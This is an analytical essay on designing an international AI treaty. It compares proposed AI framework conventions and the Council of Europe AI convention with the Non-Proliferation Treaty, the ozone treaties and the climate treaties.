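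Finding points on which states agree is difficult. As evidence of some agreement, Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which member states supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. That is enough to set an aim, but not to write an exact prohibition. Companies already sell AI agents that plan their own work, so a ban on "longer-range planning" would have to specify how far ahead an AI may plan. Governments that had agreed on the principle could easily disagree about that limit. Under the hybrid design, negotiators know where to put a ban, but they must first agree on one.

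To keep members from putting off the other subjects, the convention would list protocols that they must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The list would be incomplete, since AI will cause problems that nobody has foreseen, but it would improve on most framework conventions, which are vague about what their protocols should cover. Governments that missed a deadline would have to explain why. But members would not have to agree to anything, so a government could attend every session, reject every draft and still say that it had kept its promise.

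Villalobos and Maas would also give states economic reasons to join and comply. Members could open their markets only to companies that met international risk-management standards, or share certain benefits of AI only with states that kept the rules. Shared benefits would appeal mostly to countries without advanced AI. The United States and China would presumably supply those benefits, so they would need another reason to accept limits. Market access is a more promising incentive for them because their companies want to sell abroad, but it depends on whether enough large economies join and are willing to turn good products away.

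### The proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Canadian think tank mentioned earlier, proposes a convention with three objectives: to share the benefits of AI, to reduce its global risks, and to make legitimate decisions about its future. It lists nine possible protocols under these objectives. Three protocols on benefits cover access to AI, its use for global public goods, and the distribution of income from it. Four on risks cover public safety, concentration of power, manipulation, and military use. The last two cover how the world should make decisions about AI and hold a wider discussion about what AI to build.

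Cass-Beggs and colleagues include benefit sharing partly because they think governments are more likely to promise to share wealth before anyone has it. Their reasoning resembles Oran Young's argument about uncertainty, and both arguments are weaker when some countries already expect to be ahead.

They treat the protocol on public safety and security as urgent, and describe it in the most detail. It would sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

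| Risk | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences, based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until sufficient safety measures exist |

The protocol would also create a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, and an agency to set standards and monitor how states apply them. A joint laboratory would do the research that the protocol removed from national control, and another body would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest building on existing organisations where possible.

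The rule for extreme risks is close to what campaigners against superintelligence want, since it would forbid development until people knew how to make it safe. But the proposal puts this rule in a protocol, whereas Villalobos and Maas would put their prohibitions in the convention. If the ban is in a protocol, a state could join the convention, take part in its conferences and benefit from the protocol on access to AI without accepting the ban. Putting the ban in the convention would prevent that, but it might also keep the state from joining at all.

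Cass-Beggs and colleagues would shorten the delay between the two steps by asking governments to adopt the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible and improve them over time. The framework method allows this, and negotiators have sometimes adopted a convention and a protocol on the same day. But this removes much of the benefit of postponing hard questions, because delegates would have to decide early which systems belonged at each level. A core group of states could start the safety protocol, which would eventually have to apply to everyone. If that group did not include the United States and China, it could set up the institutions and test its standards but could not stop the leading companies from building a prohibited system.

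### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

Members of the convention must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must follow principles such as transparency, equality, privacy and accountability. People whose rights an AI system violates should have a remedy, and should get enough information to contest decisions that relied heavily on the system. Each member must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". It must consider whether certain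 uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself whether to impose one. Within two years of joining, it must report to the conference of the parties on what it has done.

These duties may require little change. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that the word "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. It adds that the convention applies existing human rights obligations to AI and does not create new ones.

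The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still covers those activities. The rules for private companies are loose. A member has to address the risks that companies create, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. Norway and the European Union chose to apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

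A further exception covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most important gap for loss of control, because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it. Even if testing such a model were judged to threaten human rights, and so fell under the convention, a member could respond with voluntary measures if a company had built the model, and would have no duties under the convention if its army had built it. The drafters were not trying to prevent a loss-of-control catastrophe. In their explanatory report, they limit the treaty to the Council's own subjects and say they do not intend to regulate AI technologies as such.

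The Council of Europe's AI convention uses the word "framework" in a different sense from Villalobos and Maas. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice to a 2020 feasibility study. Unlike an ordinary convention, the study said, a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in applying them. The study proposed this form as one option and listed three advantages: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, states would be more willing to accept it, and it would not hold back innovation with rigid rules. National governments could fill in the details themselves, so the treaty could be complete without a protocol. The Council's earlier framework convention on national minorities, which opened for signature in 1995, has never had one.

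The AI convention allows for additions. Its preamble mentions "further instruments" on specific issues, and an early Council of Europe draft made clear that these could be non-binding. The conference of the parties can consider supplements, but the treaty doesn't list protocols to negotiate, set deadlines or require the conference to meet every year. Every member must accept an amendment, so if all the present signatories joined, a single member such as San Marino could block a change by not replying. China could join only by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing members.

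Stoyanova reviewed the drafts and found that negotiators had gradually weakened the protections, partly by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. But Stoyanova does not think abstract duties are necessarily weak, and expects the principles to influence how human rights law develops. They may well do so for discrimination or privacy, where courts can apply them to individual complaints. A court seems much less likely to be able to use them in time to stop a dangerous training run.

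Despite these modest demands, the convention is not yet in force. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, 20 countries and the European Union had signed it by 23 October 2026. The signatories include the United States and Britain, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the European Union is not a member. It enters into force more than three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more countries had ratified on 24 October, it would not have taken effect until February 2027.

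## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a fixed ban with inspections agreed afterwards

Campaigners against superintelligence want a treaty with an outright ban, and the Council of Europe's convention offers little precedent for one. Their main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which is older and much stricter. It opened for signature in 1968 with a precise ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members worked out the inspection procedures only after it had entered into force. Two decades earlier, the great powers had discussed a far more complete scheme but failed to agree on it.

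### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear facility that could contribute to a weapon, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

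Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put the ban first. States would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. They would keep ownership of their nuclear facilities. Each side had reason to dislike the other's plan. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States was still armed. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs under Gromyko's plan without any reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither plan took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

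Historians' explanations of why the Baruch Plan failed give only modest support for treating it as a warning against writing a complete scheme in advance, as people who favour early talks on AI do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A vaguer plan would have run into most of the same problems, and Gromyko's plan, which was vaguer about controls, also failed.

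One Soviet idea survived in the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments began negotiating in 1954. Countries would own their nuclear facilities, and international checks would verify that nobody was using them for weapons. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957. Its checks, called safeguards, combine accounting for nuclear material with inspections. The IAEA first had a chance to apply them in 1959, to Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and it issued its first general rules in 1961. By 1968, the rules covered reactors, fuel factories and the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, but not uranium enrichment. The negotiators of the NPT therefore had an inspectorate and a set of rules before they agreed on the treaty.

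### A draft with a blank article

Ireland began pressing the UN General Assembly in 1958 to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1961 the Assembly adopted the Irish resolution, which asked nuclear powers not to hand over their weapons and other states not to acquire any. The aim was clear, but the Assembly took four more years to set guidelines for negotiating a treaty. The treaty was to have no loopholes and a fair balance of duties between states with and without nuclear weapons.

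West Germany was a major reason for the delay. The United States was considering a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed jointly by NATO allies, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would rule this out. After the United States lost interest in the fleet, the two governments began private talks in autumn 1966, and by early 1967 they had agreed on the wording of the central ban. This wording prevented joint ownership of nuclear weapons but let the United States keep storing its own on allied territory.

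The United States and the Soviet Union had much more trouble with inspections. Both wanted the IAEA to be in charge, but six Western European countries already had their own inspectorate, Euratom, which legally owned the nuclear material in their civilian plants. The Soviet Union saw Euratom inspections as West Germany and its allies inspecting themselves. The West Germans and Italians objected to IAEA inspections that the nuclear powers would not have to accept, partly because they feared a commercial disadvantage. Some Americans privately sympathised with the Soviet view. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) recounts in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, warned that other blocs would copy Euratom and set up a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom".

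By June 1967, the American and Soviet foreign ministers had finished their work "minus the verification clause", according to *Nuclear Treaty* (1967) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. On 24 August, their governments gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva separate but identical drafts. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet government did not want to put its name to a joint text until the treaty was complete.

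In these drafts, Article III contained only the heading "International Control". The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which American embassies took to other governments, explained that the article "has been left blank" because the two sides had not yet found a formula that every likely member could accept. President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said he was confident that the draft would protect peaceful nuclear energy from misuse, and did not mention the blank article.

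The United States and the Soviet Union did put forward a non-proliferation treaty with its inspection article, Article III, left blank, but it was a draft for negotiation and no government signed it. The U.S. State Department told other governments that both sides considered safeguards a mandatory and integral part of the treaty. The Soviet Union then refused to submit amendments that the two sides had already agreed on other subjects until they had settled Article III. Leaving the article blank helped start talks on a draft in the Geneva committee, but then delayed the rest of the treaty for almost five months.

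### How the negotiators filled it

The solution came in mid-1967, when four American and Soviet negotiators were riding a small mountain railway above Lake Geneva. Timerbaev suggested that the treaty contain "agreements about agreements". Each state without nuclear weapons would have to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, either alone or together with other states. The Euratom countries could then negotiate as a group, while the Soviet Union could still insist that the IAEA was responsible for the result. The treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone provided a recent precedent.

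The Soviet ambassador offered a full version of the article on 1 September. According to an official history of the American arms control agency, which the U.S. State Department (2018) declassified, Soviet delegates agreed with the American lawyer George Bunn that the article could set only general principles, and that states would have to settle the exact terms with the IAEA later. Italy wanted five years for this instead of two, and its ambassador suspected a "guillotine", by which IAEA inspectors would move in automatically if Euratom missed the deadline. In Washington, according to Timerbaev, two senior State Department officials suggested dropping the obligation to accept inspections entirely. The arms control agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed the idea.

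The Soviet Union accepted an American rewording in January 1968, after the Americans agreed to say publicly that any safeguards agreement must let the IAEA give assurance that nobody was diverting nuclear material. The committee received a complete draft on 18 January. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

The negotiators had postponed fairly little. The article fixed who had to accept safeguards, which material they would cover, what they were for, and which organisation would run them. It also required the first members to begin negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and to bring an agreement into force within eighteen months after that, which gave them until March 1972.

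### What the treaty settled and what it left open

| Question | Text signed in 1968 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Who may keep nuclear weapons | Members that had built and exploded one before 1 January 1967 | Unchanged; five states qualify |
| What other members must not do | Receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | Unchanged |
| Who must accept safeguards | Every member without nuclear weapons, on all its peaceful nuclear material | Unchanged, though some members were years late |
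| How inspectors work | Left to agreements with the IAEA | Model agreement in 1971, Additional Protocol in 1997 |
| What "manufacture" means | No definition | Still no definition |
| Whether members may supply countries that accept only partial safeguards | Unclear | The main exporters required full safeguards from 1992, with an exception for India from 2008 |
| How long the treaty lasts | 25 years, then a decision by its members | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |

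The central ban was exact about which states it covered, because it set a cut-off date for having tested a bomb. China had tested one in 1964, before the cut-off, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state, as it did in 1992. India tested one in 1974, after the cut-off, and could join only by giving up its weapons. Neither case required a panel of experts to decide. The ban also covered nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because the same device would work as a bomb.

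The ban's exact scope was less clear. *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), by the physicist James Acton, points out that the treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, the chief American negotiator, gave the Senate a test based on purpose. A state would probably be breaking the treaty if the facts showed that it was trying to acquire a nuclear explosive. Building a prototype would count, and so would making parts useful only in a bomb. But Foster said that enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would be lawful under safeguards.

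A state could therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the ban, provided that it accepted inspections and did not reveal its intentions. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified records, shows that American officials worried during the negotiations that a state might lawfully collect what it needed and then withdraw.

The deliberate vagueness about NATO, which got the superpowers past a dispute in 1967, has also lasted. The treaty forbids the transfer of "control" over nuclear weapons, but American bombs remain in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them in a war. Later governments have argued about this for more than half a century, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) treats the legality of the arrangement as still unresolved.

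### The inspections that came later

The IAEA's members set up a committee in 1970 to write a model safeguards agreement, and the agency's board approved the text, known as INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. Under such an agreement, a state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts, measure samples and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They are supposed to notice in time if a state diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at eight kilograms for plutonium.

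This was quick for a committee open to every member of the agency, and it suggests that governments can settle inspection procedures after signing a ban. West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb, had the most to lose and were more careful. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975, and Japan signed in early 1970 but did not ratify until 1976. By then Euratom had concluded its agreement with the IAEA, and Japan had obtained assurances of equal treatment. Both countries were willing to sign a ban while the inspection terms were missing, but not to be bound by it. Foster had told Washington in September 1967 that the Euratom countries could hold back their ratifications "if negotiations became sticky", according to the U.S. State Department history.

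The treaty set a deadline for safeguards agreements but no penalty for missing it, so a state could join and then stall. North Korea joined in 1985 and should have had an agreement in force within about eighteen months. It took more than six years, partly because the IAEA first sent it the wrong form, and in the meantime it ran a reactor that produced plutonium.

Iraq exposed a larger gap in the inspections. It had ratified the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings on a site the IAEA had been visiting. The model agreement entitled the IAEA to check that a state had declared all its material, but in practice its inspectors had concentrated on what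 the state showed them.

The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. Accepting one is voluntary, though. Iran, one of the states that worried others most, signed in 2003 but never ratified its protocol, and stopped applying it in 2021.

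Governments could make this improvement without amending the NPT. The American negotiator Adrian Fisher had told the Geneva committee in January 1968 that the IAEA could change its safeguards system without a treaty amendment. This helped, because amendments need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Even so, the main improvement to the model agreement took 26 years, and it came only after the accidental discovery of a weapons programme following a war.

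### The record since 1970

In 1963, John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today, nine have them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists the places thought in the mid-1960s to be technically able to build a bomb within ten years: Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Only India and Israel did so, and neither joined the treaty. Pakistan and North Korea, which also built bombs, were not on the list. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

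The treaty probably deserves a fair share of the credit for this, though it is hard to say how much. Kennedy's estimate was a warning, so a lower number does not show by itself that the treaty worked. Some of the eleven had American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to stop their programmes. But the treaty gave that pressure a legal basis, and it allowed neighbours to give up the bomb together, with inspectors to reassure them.

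North Korea is the treaty's clearest failure. In 1992, inspectors found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, and in February 1993 they asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, it revived the notice and announced that it would be out the next day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. In 1967, the U.S. State Department had called the withdrawal clause a significant improvement on an earlier treaty's, because a departing state would have to give its reasons to the UN Security Council. North Korea gave its reasons, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

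The treaty's draft of August 1967 would have lasted indefinitely, but the final text required members to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it. In May 1995, with a long record to judge by, they made it permanent without a vote. The nuclear powers reaffirmed at the same time that they would seek to eliminate their arsenals, a promise in Article VI whose legal force is still disputed. But states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, and they have had less influence over the nuclear powers since.

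The treaty's latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome. The talks broke down largely over one sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward for adoption.

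Conferences in 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement. Elbahtimy (2026) noted in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that members had never before failed three times in a row. The treaty still binds its 191 parties, as the UN's disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can go on inspecting without a conference document. But the main meeting at which members could settle open questions about the treaty now produces very little, and the next one is in 2031.

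### How far the analogy with AI goes

The NPT is good evidence that governments can agree on a ban before they know exactly how inspectors will check compliance. They presented a draft with no inspection article, signed a treaty that only outlined the inspections, and wrote the procedures after it was in force.

Supporters of an AI treaty would start with much less, however. When the NPT was negotiated, everyone knew what the bomb could do, and an agency had been inspecting reactors for years. AI has no equivalent inspectorate, and states would still have to develop much of the technology for verification. Hatz also lists differences that researchers often raise: AI is largely software, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Governments have no shared understanding of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Controls on chips partly resemble controls on uranium,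 but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied and released.

The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up very little in 1968, which is partly why they could press other governments to join. They promised not to spread weapons that they mostly did not want to share anyway, and went on building their own. Their combined stockpile later peaked at between 60,000 and 80,000 warheads, by Timerbaev's figures. New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* quotes Charles de Gaulle, who called the result "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". France stayed out until 1992.

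A ban on superintelligence would mainly burden the leading countries, the United States and China, which would have to stop their own companies from building what they most want to build. Their position would be closer to that of West Germany or Japan in 1968 than to that of the superpowers. A ban would have the advantage that nobody has a superintelligent system yet, so the treaty would not have to let some countries keep theirs, and China could not complain of a permanent American privilege as India complained about the NPT. But an American lead in chips and models would survive the treaty and would matter again if the ban ever ended. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the superpowers accepted the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both gained from stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the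 major powers see the benefits of restraint in a similar way.

Most people consider the NPT a success, even though five countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons outside it or after leaving it. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comments on this record in its draft AI treaty. It compares the danger of a single superintelligence, built by a country outside the treaty, to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If this is right, the NPT's results would be nowhere near good enough for an AI treaty, and a gap like the one in Iraq could be fatal if inspectors found it only afterwards.

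Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning which policies would not transfer is also useful. The most practical lesson here may come from West Germany and Japan. Both had a great deal to lose, and they signed the ban early but waited five or six years to ratify it, until they knew what the inspectors would be allowed to do. The United States and China might well do the same with an AI treaty, which would not bind either country in the meantime.

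## Ozone and climate: two framework treaties with different results

Supporters of early negotiation also cite the 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 framework convention on climate change. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contained its central ban from the start, both began with no binding limits. Governments have since almost eliminated the main chemicals that destroy ozone, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds since 1992.

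### The Vienna Convention

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up into the layer and release chlorine that breaks ozone down. Nobody had yet measured such a loss, and estimates of its eventual size kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated a loss of 16.5 per cent in 1979, but lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, a year before governments adopted the Vienna Convention.

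The text in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) shows that the convention requires very little of its members. They must take "appropriate measures" against damage to the ozone layer, according to their means. They must also cooperate in research, exchange data and report to the conference of the parties. They need to control an activity only "should it be found" that it does harm or is likely to. No article obliges them to use less of any substance. CFCs appear only in an annex on research, which lists them with carbon dioxide, hydrogen, water and other substances that scientists thought might alter the ozone layer.

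Governments had also hoped to agree on a protocol on CFCs, but the working group drafting it became deadlocked. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, most of which had already restricted CFCs in spray cans, wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had.

The 36 states at the conference therefore adopted a vague convention without the protocol. In a resolution passed the same day, they asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to restart drafting the protocol and to call a conference on it "if possible in 1987", according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985). They also urged countries to limit CFCs in the meantime as far as practicable.

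Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, and for the next two years researchers argued over whether CFCs, solar activity or changing winds were to blame. The aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came in the autumn of 1987, too late for the negotiators to use, so they agreed on the first cuts while the cause was still in dispute.

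### The Montreal Protocol

A late UNEP draft of the protocol required members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs within "[eight] [ten] years", with brackets marking the numbers still in dispute. Governments settled on a deadline between the two and adopted the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) required members to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. From 1992, they also had to stop increasing their use of three halons, chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay these limits by ten years.

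The Montreal Protocol weighted each substance by how much ozone it destroyed. A tonne of one halon counted as much as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs, and a country could choose which substances within a group to cut, as long as the group's weighted total stayed within the limit. The annex listed another halon's weight as "to be determined", and the negotiators left the procedure for dealing with violations to the members' first meeting. But they settled everything a company needed to know to meet the first deadline.

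The most unusual part of the protocol is its adjustment procedure. At least every four years, panels of experts review the science, the technology and the costs. Members can then change the size and timing of the cuts for any substance already on the list. They must first try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, the 1987 text let two thirds of those voting decide, provided that they represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after official notification. A member that objects can avoid the change only by leaving the protocol, which it can do only after four years and with a further year's notice. Under the usual procedure for annexes, by contrast, a state can exempt itself by objecting in writing.

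Members soon used this procedure. In London in June 1990, they agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, with extra time for developing countries. The change was in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in 1992, five years after the signing, they brought the date forward to 1996. The original target had been a 50 per cent cut by the late 1990s. Members have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The possibility of losing a vote may have made governments readier to compromise, but that is hard to prove.

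Members cannot add a new chemical in this way. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They have adopted five, starting in London, where they also changed the voting rule. The amendment text from UNEP replaces the condition about consumption with a requirement for a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. This gave developing countries a collective veto, and they also gained a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

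The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted these gases to replace CFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The countries that signed the ozone convention in 1985 could not have expected it to lead to an agreement to limit warming. At least 164 parties have ratified the amendment, and WMO, the UN's meteorological agency, expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

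The protocol has largely worked. Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. If present policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. The ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2025 it was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

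The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still has gaps. Under a later amendment, it does not count substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these substances escaped, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that the leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol also relies on countries to report their own production. In 2018, scientists discovered from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Inspectors had not caught the violation, but anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas.

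### From the climate convention to Paris

In December 1990, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The committee finished in May 1992, and the convention entered into force in March 1994. Its aim is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify that level. Industrialised countries promised policies aimed at returning their emissions to the 1990 level. The United States had made sure that this goal was not binding.

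The convention required its members to review at their first conference whether these promises were adequate. The members met in Berlin in 1995 and decided that the promises were inadequate. The resulting Berlin Mandate gave negotiators two years to write emission targets for industrialised countries and ruled out any new commitments for developing ones.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialised countries and the European Community exact, binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, which together amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from the 1990 level. The targets were a cut of 8 per cent for the European Community, a cut of 7 per cent for the United States and an increase of 8 per cent for Australia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, because the Senate had already made clear it would reject any deal that exempted developing countries. Harvard International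 Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that such strict, collectively negotiated targets probably put some countries off joining.

Most countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, partly because industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990 and partly because some governments bought emission credits abroad. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, largely in countries without targets. Both protocols were meant to be fair to developing countries. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to meet the same obligations as other countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they had no emission limits, even after China's emissions overtook those of the United States around 2006.

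In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a treaty with commitments for all major emitters. A group of leaders wrote a short accord instead, but a handful of countries objected, so the conference could only "take note" of it. The accord did set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Governments had taken 17 years to put a number on "dangerous" warming, and the goal still did not specify how much each country had to cut.

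The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own emissions target. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Each must submit a more ambitious target every five years but has no legal duty to meet it. Harvard International Review notes that scholars credit this freedom with attracting almost every country. However, it also lets governments choose weak targets, and they may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

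The Paris Agreement was also unfinished at signature. Members adopted most of its rulebook, including rules for reporting emissions, in 2018, two years after the agreement entered into force. They settled the main rules for trading emission credits in 2021. The missing rules caused relatively little trouble. The hard question was who would cut emissions and by how much, and members avoided it by letting each government decide for itself.

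### Emissions and the American withdrawal

Fossil fuels produced about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1992 and about 38 billion in 2025. *UN Climate Talks*, the Council on Foreign Relations' timeline of the negotiations, concludes that leaders have failed to slow the rise in global temperature. The latest annual conference, in Turkey in November 2026, ended with few meaningful commitments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*. The group, which campaigns for stronger climate policy, blamed rich countries for blocking money for poorer ones and oil-producing states for resisting a move away from fossil fuels.

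The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its withdrawal from the convention itself is due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). In February 2026 it became the first country to give notice of leaving the convention. Trump sent no delegation to the climate talks in Turkey, the second year in a row that the United States had stayed away (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would have to rejoin the convention too.

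The convention may still have made a difference. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UN analysts expected existing policies to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025, that estimate had fallen to about 2.8°C. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes the UN's 2026 report, which projected 2.6°C of warming if countries also kept their pledges. That was 0.3°C more than the previous year's projection, partly because the United States had abandoned its pledge.

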